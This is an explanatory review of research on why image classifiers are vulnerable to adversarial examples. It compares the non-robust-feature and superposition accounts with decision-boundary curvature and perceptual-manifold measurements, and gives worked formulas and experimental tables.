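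In another version of the experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled clothing pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. He concluded that both experiments, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, are forms of distillation, in which one network's labels transfer what it has learned to another network.

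Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but argue that the new network learns features from the half-trained one. The half-trained network may have labelled a horse on grass as a frog because it associated green backgrounds with frogs. That association is wrong for this horse but useful across the dataset, so learning it helps the new network. If the half-trained network's errors came from patterns with no value on new images, copying those errors would not help.

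Wallace's results make the original experiment less mysterious by showing that wrong labels from a trained network can be informative, whether or not the images are perturbed. But they don't explain the fixed-target result, in which the unaltered part of each picture consistently indicates the wrong class. Another experiment in the same discussion also shows that matching a trained network's answers isn't enough to make labels informative.

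### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples with no useful features in them. His attack on a network f also uses ten other networks fᵢ, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each step follows

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · ( ∇L(f, xₜ, t) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, xₜ, y) ) )

where t is the target class and y the true one. The first gradient moves the image towards an error by f, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct answer. Patterns that all eleven networks use should cancel out, leaving weaknesses peculiar to f.

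Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. In the table, transfer is the share of attacks that also made a newly trained network predict the target class. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the altered images.

| Attack | Budget | Transfer (%) | Accuracy on true labels (%) | Accuracy on shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞ 8/255 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
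| Nakkiran's | L∞ 8/255 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD | L2 2.5 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's | L2 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack fooled f about 99% of the time, yet the new network trained on the mislabelled images learned nothing from the perturbations and recognised the visible content instead. So a standard network also has errors close to natural images that do not depend on useful features. Nakkiran writes that whether adversarial examples use such features depends on how you find them.

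Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw support for their account of transfer, since examples from which networks learn nothing also hardly transfer. They also stressed that networks trained on fixed targets learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible content. That held in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's L2 version, but under his L∞ budget the network trained on PGD examples matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones.

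Nakkiran also built a problem in which, he argues, the data contain no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of only 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Overfitting can therefore cause adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin had found for a linear classifier that had to fit noisy images.

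### Features that help only with labels

Li and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that a pattern should count as a real feature only if it is useful for more than predicting labels. They trained new networks on images like those in the earlier control, which carry the non-robust features of a standard network. They used three training methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then used labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's internal responses.

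Li and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy relative to its accuracy with natural images, and included ordinary training with labels as a fourth method. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for images carrying robust features and 0.307 for images carrying non-robust ones. They call non-robust features shortcuts that are specific to one way of learning.

This does not refute the 2019 result, which calls a feature useful if it only correlates with the label. The test is also hard because each image looks mostly like a randomly chosen picture whose visible content is unrelated to its label. A network trained to fill in patches or remove noise reduces its error most by modelling that content. Learning a faint pattern reduces the error little, however well the pattern predicts the label.

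In the experiments, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Sharing the data is evidently not enough for transfer, and the networks also need similar objectives. This again suggests that the objective helps determine which patterns a network relies on.

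### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples exploit features of the data and how many are "adversarial bugs", errors peculiar to one network. They took each example made for one network and measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four others, which differed from the first only in their random seeds. They scored this change so that 1 means a change as large as the difference between natural images of the two classes, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

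On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the adversarial examples were bugs at the smallest perturbation budgets, while most attacks at larger budgets exploited features. Adversarial training protected against the bugs, and attacks then needed a larger budget, about 32/255, to manipulate features.

This measure uses transfer to identify features, so it can't be independent evidence that features cause transfer. Another test doesn't rely on transfer. The team made examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The two kinds of example therefore differ in more than whether they transfer.

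Ilyas and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their findings do not rule out other causes. The fixed-target experiment shows that standard attacks can exploit patterns that predict the label on new images, so a network fitted without any accidents could still be vulnerable. Some adversarial examples may still arise in other ways, and the network's internal structure may play a part. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for instance, links non-robust features to superposition, a rival explanation in which features inside the network interfere with each other.

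## Interference between features that share too few dimensions

The theory of non-robust features describes which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. According to another theory, adversarial examples occur because the network has too little space to store these patterns. Each layer represents an image as a fixed-length list of numbers, called activations. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the last hidden layer has 512 activations, but the network must distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes.

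Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so a point farther along the direction for fur means more fur. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of arrows of length 1 along them, which is typically about 0.04 for two random directions in 512 dimensions. In superposition, a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more than d features in d dimensions.

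### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap of v₁ and v₂ is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other two pairs have the same overlap. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the single point h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads the strength of feature 1 by taking the dot product with v₁:

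v₁ · h = a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2

The last two terms are interference. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A rectified linear unit replaces the negative readings with zero, which recovers all three strengths exactly. Errors occur only when more than one feature is active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then features 2 and 3 are both inactive on about 90% of the inputs where feature 1 is active.

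An attacker can choose the rare combinations. Suppose feature 1 has a strength of 0.2 and the others are at zero. Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.1 each halves the reading of feature 1, and raising them by 0.2 reduces it to zero, although feature 1 has not changed. The three arrows then cancel, so h is the same as for a blank input.

With so few features, the attacker would do better to lower feature 1 directly. Interference becomes more useful to the attacker as the number of features grows. If a layer packs 100 features into 20 dimensions, the typical overlap can't be smaller than about 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 features by just 0.01, with signs that match the overlaps, then moves the reading of feature 1 by about 0.2 (99 × 0.01 × 0.2). The calculation is the same as for the panda image, with overlaps in place of weights.

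### The first link to adversarial examples

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed this link after training small networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the rectified linear unit. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When features were often active, the networks represented only as many features as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks began to represent them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Without the ReLU, superposition never lowers the loss, because nothing filters out the interference.

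In a network without superposition, the weights that link the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can alter the first output through every input with a non-zero weight. Here ε is a small overlap between features, not the attack budget. Gradient attacks often failed because most of the rectified linear units output zero, so the researchers calculated strong attacks from the weights. With an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

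Elhage and colleagues point out that more data may not protect against adversarial examples, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. Their explanation therefore differs from those based on overfitting. They are reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes vulnerability or merely accompanies it. They first trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and a single gradient step within the same relative budget did more damage. With the attack from 2022, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability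 was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other.

Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, so this experiment does not completely isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparse models look more robust, which would hide part of that effect.

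In the second experiment, they trained the models on an even mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity, and it halved the average interference in the models they compared in detail. The robust models often withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

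The third experiment used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Because nobody knows the true features of such a network, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Using the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

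Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and could think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct no matter how much the features overlap.

They also counted active autoencoder features. In the last layer, the average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 after a single-step attack and 351 after PGD. We would expect the jump under PGD if attacks push on many interfering features at once. But an autoencoder may need more features to describe any unusual activation, whatever the cause.

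Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. Their experiments support this causal claim in toy models. In ResNet-18, they could change only robustness, not superposition, so those results don't show that superposition makes a real network vulnerable.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues worked out what the best attack should look like if it exploits overlaps between features. The paper first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

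Their network maps an input to a point h in m dimensions, then computes a score w_c · h for each of k classes. Input i moves h along the direction vᵢ. To change the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. Changing input i by δᵢ changes that difference by δᵢ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), so under an L2 budget the best attack changes each input in proportion to its effect:

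δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

Suppose there are three classes with one input each, and wᵢ = vᵢ. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w_t − w_s is (−1, 1), so the attack lowers input 1 and raises input 2. If v₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the formula gives δ₃ = 0, so input 3 doesn't change. If v₃ = (1, −1)/√2, it gives δ₃ = −1.41, compared with −1 and 1 for the other two inputs. The attack then changes input 3 the most, even though input 3 is evidence for neither class 1 nor class 2. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the difference comes from how the directions are arranged.

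The team trained such networks on an artificial task. Each input consists of k groups of numbers, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. The team could therefore recompute the correct label after every perturbation and count only real errors. Although the network has no rectified linear units, it can use superposition because small interference does not change which score is largest.

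PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions and 1 for identical ones. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the gradient of a linear network is always a mixture of such directions, even if no classes overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

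Tests that vary the amount of overlap are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the team found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The table shows robust accuracy (%) at an L2 budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension rises from one to four.

| Network | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
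| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The extra wrong answers that come with more classes can't explain these results, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two. In another test, the team kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

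### Transfer between similar arrangements

Rotating all the feature directions in a layer together does not change how much any two of them overlap. Two networks whose features are arranged in the same shape therefore have the same best attacks, even if their weights differ.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this explains transfer by varying which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours were often active together, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

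Under the non-robust features explanation, attacks transfer between two networks because the networks share patterns. Here the networks with independent inputs all relied on the same evidence, the group sums, yet their attacks hardly transferred. In this task at least, attacks transfer well only if the networks share the overlaps between features as well as the features themselves.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

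The team then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which must overlap heavily in a two-dimensional layer but need not in a ten-dimensional one. For each successful attack, the team used the overlaps to predict how the perturbation would change the scores of the eight classes other than the original answer and the new one, then compared the predictions with the actual changes. The attacks in the table had an L∞ budget of 2/255.

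| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

In the narrowest layer, the overlaps predict an attack's side effects well. For example, a perturbation that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer when strong weight decay confined the activations to a few dimensions.

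The accuracy under attack casts doubt on the claim that these overlaps cause the vulnerability. The average overlap falls by four fifths as the number of dimensions rises from two to ten, but accuracy under attack barely rises. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still gets right under attack falls from 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images improves with more dimensions. But the figures are equally strong evidence against overlap in this layer being the main cause. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still be responsible, and a weaker attack might reveal a larger difference. The team claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

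### Whether robust training works by reducing superposition

If networks became robust by reducing superposition, adversarial training should reduce it consistently. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

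F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the true amount is known, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

On simple tasks, high-capacity networks gained effective features during adversarial training, even as they became more robust. On harder tasks or with less capacity, networks lost features. The team found this split across several architectures, including ResNet-18, and on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. A network can evidently become more robust without reducing superposition. The harm might still depend on which features overlap, which F would not show because it counts features without measuring their arrangement.

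*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers a reason why superposition and adversarial vulnerability often fall together. Its toy model had 30 features with large values, representing robust features, and 70 with small values, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained network needed less superposition. On this view, the fall in superposition is a by-product of removing non-robust features.

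The experiment's design almost guaranteed this result. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1, while the small features never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any small feature, regardless of how the network stored it.

### Vulnerability without superposition

Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because the linear classifier that misclassified 99% of altered 3s and 7s has no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions. Features such as fur and grass already overlap in the pixels, but this isn't superposition, because the overlap is a property of the images and would remain however wide the network was. In a deep network, interference may be one way that many small changes add up to a large one.

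The superposition and non-robust feature accounts both attribute adversarial errors to features that help on natural data, so neither predicts that more data of the same kind will remove the errors. Both also predict that making a network robust will lower its accuracy, because it has to lose useful features.

The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile, and each explains a case that the other does not. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the coordinate v was fragile because the classes lay close together along it, and extra dimensions in a hidden layer would not have changed that. In the task with group sums, the correct rule has no adversarial examples, and the networks became vulnerable only when they had too few dimensions.

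It is harder to explain by superposition alone why networks learned from mislabelled adversarial images. If an attack makes one network classify a dog as a cat by activating many unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat", a second network whose features overlap differently should learn nothing useful about cats from that image. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine interfering but useful features, which would help the second network only if its features overlapped in a similar way. Superposition better explains Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which hardly transferred between networks and taught a new network nothing, as we would expect if they exploited overlaps specific to one network.

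If non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples, removing them from the training images should by itself make a network more robust. Adding dimensions without changing the images should do so if superposition is the main cause. Ilyas and colleagues obtained partial robustness by changing the images, whereas widening the last layer of the vision transformers barely improved accuracy under attack.

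## Measuring the boundaries and regions that networks learn

Most of the explanations so far imply something about the shape of the fitted function, such as where its decision boundary runs or how much of input space it assigns to each class. Two 2026 studies measured these properties in trained networks. Paiton and colleagues mapped the boundary around individual photographs, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated the extent of the whole region that a network confidently assigns to a class.

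### Fifty perpendicular routes to an error

An ordinary attack finds one short route from an image to an error. Paiton's team wanted to know how many independent routes there are. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image x, they searched for the shortest perturbation δ₁ that causes an error, then for the shortest perturbation δ₂ that causes an error and is at right angles to δ₁, and so on. Step m of the search is

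minimise over δₘ: 1 / L(θ, x + δₘ, y) + κ · ‖δₘ‖₂

The network must misclassify x + δₘ, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and δₘ must be perpendicular to all earlier perturbations. As in the 2013 search, one term of the objective rewards misclassification and the other penalises the length of δₘ. A binary search sets κ, the balance between the two terms.

Some earlier studies chose their directions first and then cut out-of-range pixel values back to the valid range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton's team checked one of these methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Their own optimiser satisfies all the conditions throughout. It found 50 directions for every image, the maximum the team set to limit computation.

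The team studied two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with standard training and with adversarial training at a budget of 0.5. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the two ResNet-50 networks after each image moves a given L2 distance along its first or tenth direction. The figures are scaled to start at each network's accuracy on the full test set, so 51.4 in the second row means the network classified 54 of the 100 images correctly.

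| L2 distance | Standard, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

Even along the tenth direction, a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.25, or about one level per pixel value, caused the standard network to make an error on 89 of the 100 images. The distance to an error grew fastest over the first few directions. The perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction for the standard network and beyond about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

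These are distances along the 50 axes, and the boundary might be much farther away between them. To check, the team drew 100 random mixtures of the first n directions and followed each one until the network's answer changed. The average distance rose smoothly as n increased, and the boundary was only occasionally much farther away between the axes. However, the team counted a boundary point only if it was a valid image. This left as few as 40% of the random directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, so the averages describe only part of each subspace.

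The two architectures gave similar results, and the training method mattered far more. On MNIST, adversarial training also moved the boundary farther from the images, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of them. The team thinks it found so few because many pixels in those images are already fully black or white.

### How the boundary bends

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, so a very large circle is almost flat. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A saddle curves upwards from front to back and downwards from side to side. In the input space of CIFAR-10, the boundary is a surface with 3,071 dimensions. At each point it has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface.

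To calculate them, let F(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. The boundary between the two classes is where F is zero. In a direction v along the boundary, with v of length 1, the curvature is

−vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

H is the table of second derivatives of F, which describe how the gradient changes from point to point. If F is linear, H is zero and the boundary is flat. With this sign convention, the curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

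A network of rectified linear units consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula would miss the bends where the pieces meet. Paiton's team avoided this by training networks with smooth units, which had little effect on accuracy. They also tested their method on spheres, whose curvature is known, and got the right answer to within rounding error. Formulas from two earlier groups gave wrong answers on this test, often by a wide margin.

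The team then measured the boundary's curvature for 50 images, at the boundary points along each image's first ten directions. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, and in the standard network the average tended to be negative. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than at points between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training flattened it in both places, especially close to the images. The difference between standard and adversarial training was much clearer along the adversarial directions than along random ones.

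### What this means for pockets and linearity

Most random mixtures of the 50 directions would miss small, isolated pockets of error, so the smooth rise in distance is evidence against the pockets suggested in 2013. Paiton and colleagues don't say whether their results are also evidence against the 2014 claim that networks are too linear, but there is a simple argument that they are.

If the ten class scores were exactly linear around an image, the boundary would consist of at most nine flat sheets, one for each wrong class. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the search would run out of directions that reach a sheet after nine steps, because all the remaining directions would be parallel to the sheets. The search found 50 directions, so the scores of both the standard and the adversarially trained network must bend within the length of these perturbations, provided the search came close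 to the shortest perturbation at each step.

The flattening of the boundary after adversarial training supports the same conclusion, but the measurements don't show whether a flatter boundary helps make a network robust or is a side effect of moving the boundary away from the data.

A linear approximation still predicts a good deal. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines how often PGD succeeds when it can change an image only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a random selection of k of the n pixel values. Success depends on the budget and on k through a single quantity:

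ε · (k/n)^(1/q)

Here q is 1 for the L∞ norm and 2 for the L2 norm. A linear score gives exactly this trade-off. An attacker who can change only half as many pixel values can shift the score only half as far, and so needs twice the L∞ budget to shift it by the same amount. The gradient can therefore be a good guide to how vulnerable a network is, even though the boundary is curved.

### The region a network assigns to a class

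Fifty directions are a small part of 3,072, and the boundary study tells us nothing about inputs far from any photograph. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole of input space. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. On their theory, this region is so large that every image lies close to it.

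Several earlier theories also involve dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasized the large number of directions leading away from a low-dimensional data manifold, and the proofs from concentration of measure rely on the dimension of the input space. Both numbers are the same for every network trained on the same images, whereas the dimension of a perceptual manifold can differ between networks, so it could also help explain why some networks are more robust than others.

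The team collected samples from a perceptual manifold by starting from noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then raised ln p(c | x) with a procedure much like PGD, but with no limit on how much the image could change, until the network's confidence in class c passed 0.9.

They gathered up to a million samples for a class and estimated the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary appreciably:

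d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of D perpendicular directions, the principal axes of the sample cloud. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D, and if only one is nonzero, the ratio is 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18, or 2.

The two-nearest-neighbours estimate uses only local distances. For each sample, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. When points lie evenly on a surface with d dimensions, the share of samples with a ratio of at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d). Half of the ratios are then below 1.41 if d is 2, and below 1.035 if d is 20. With the N ratios sorted from smallest to largest, the estimate is

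d_2NN = −Σ ln μᵢ · ln(1 − i/N) / Σ (ln μᵢ)²

It needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, so for large values it is only a lower bound.

| Network and images | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Two neighbours, network | Two neighbours, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
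| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (D = 3,072) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms (D = 150,528) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet (D = 150,528) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

Salvatore's team calls the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. There would be exponentially many images that a network confidently calls a cat but a person does not.

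### CLIP and a meaningless caption

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions instead of fixed class labels. The model converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between those lists measures how well the image and text match. The study included CLIP to test whether the large regions come from training on class labels. For CLIP, a perceptual manifold is the set of images that score at least 0.6 against a given caption.

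Real photographs score only about 0.3 against captions like "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. A threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes almost all ordinary photographs. The region it defines consists almost entirely of images made by an optimiser, and the samples look like noise.

The team also tried the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" and obtained the same dimension as for captions of real scenes, within statistical error. This suggests that a search can push CLIP's score far above its normal range for any text, so the dimension measured for "a photo of a bedroom" is little evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

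### The ellipsoid model

Why would a region with more dimensions be closer to every image? Salvatore's team answered with a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. A coordinate drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the squared difference between the point and the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6 per coordinate. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions and can't shorten the distance there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

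The team simulated this for D = 3,072, with half-axes drawn at random between 6 and 30. The squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. For the full-dimensional ellipsoids, the formula gives only 11, because R is 19.3 and √(3072/6) is 22.6. This is too low because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives a squared distance of about 52, in line with the simulation.

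This fall looks bigger than it is because the distances are squared. The distance itself drops from about 22 to about 7, whereas for 98 of the 100 images in the boundary study, the standard ResNet-50 made an error within a distance of 0.25. The team's own measurements from random points were also close to zero for standard networks, so the model explains only part of the closeness.

The distance also depends on the region's size, not just its dimension. A tiny ball can have all 3,072 dimensions, but its R is almost zero, so the formula gives a squared distance of 512, the same as for a single point. The region in the model is close because the team gave it long half-axes. They chose the range of lengths so that the ellipsoid's volume roughly matched an estimate for a standard network, but that estimate also treated the perceptual manifold as an ellipsoid.

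### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has as many dimensions as the input space. Confidence changes continuously, so every image above the threshold has a small ball of images around it that are also above the threshold, and a ball extends in every direction. This is true even of the most robust networks, and of people, who still see a cat when every pixel of the photograph has faint noise added. The dimension estimates are therefore best understood as measures of how widely a particular set of samples spreads.

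That spread depends on where the search begins. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before any network is involved. The samples from standard networks hardly moved from their starting points. Nearly all their variances were close to 0.1, and the samples had about the same power at every spatial frequency, as white noise does.

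We can check how closely the results match pure noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio in a predictable way. When every pixel value is observed, the relation is approximately

1/estimate ≈ 1/N + 1/d

where N is the number of samples and d the true value. For a million samples of uniform noise, this gives about 3,063 when D is 3,072 and about 130,800 when D is 150,528. The reported figures for the standard networks are about 3,060 for CIFAR-10 and just over 130,000 for ImageNet. The estimates are almost exactly what the starting noise would produce by itself.

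A different starting point would give a different participation ratio for the same network. Images of a single uniform colour vary in only three directions, one each for red, green and blue. If the search started from these images and the network needed only tiny changes to become confident, the ratio would stay near 3. If it started from photographs of cats that the network already classifies with more than 90% confidence, it would stop at once, and the ratio would be about 10, as for natural images. The difference between 3,060 and 10 therefore mostly reflects the difference between noise and photographs.

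The experiment still shows that, after a tiny change, a standard network will confidently assign almost any noise image to whichever class the search targets, although a person sees only noise. Standard training never penalises such confidence. When Salvatore's team started the search for trucks from photographs of other things, the distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks.

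### Cutting the region with random planes

An earlier study of the same kind of region, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a fact about dimensions instead of the spread of noise. Two flat objects in a space of D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In a room, for example, a line generally meets a plane, because 1 + 2 = 3, but two lines usually miss each other.

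One way to measure the region that a network assigns to a class is to take a training image from another class, choose a random flat subspace with k dimensions that passes through it, and search that subspace for an input that the network assigns to the target class. The search is repeated with larger k until the network's confidence in the target class typically reaches 50%. If that happens at k*, the effective dimension of the region is D − k*, where D is the number of input dimensions. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class, so fewer than 72 random directions were typically enough to reach 50% confidence.

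This is better evidence that the regions are extensive, because the search starts from photographs and the random directions are unrelated to the target class. But the method measures only how large a region appears from the starting image, so a large region far away can give the same result as a small one nearby.

The trend across networks was the opposite of the one reported in 2026. Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in networks that were trained on more data, had wider layers, or were more robust to noise and other common image distortions. Networks trained on random labels, which can't generalise at all, had lower dimensions. The one exception was averaging the outputs of several networks, which raised accuracy but lowered the dimension.

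Two of the four researchers, Fort and Ganguli, also co-wrote the 2026 study. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the earlier one concerns ordinary distortions rather than attacks, but they make it hard to argue that a high dimension is harmful in itself.

### The correlation across 18 networks

The main evidence that perceptual manifolds matter for robustness comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds by both estimates. The squared distance from random noise to the manifolds also rose with robust accuracy, from near zero to about 600, which is more than the squared distance of 512 between two random points. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet.

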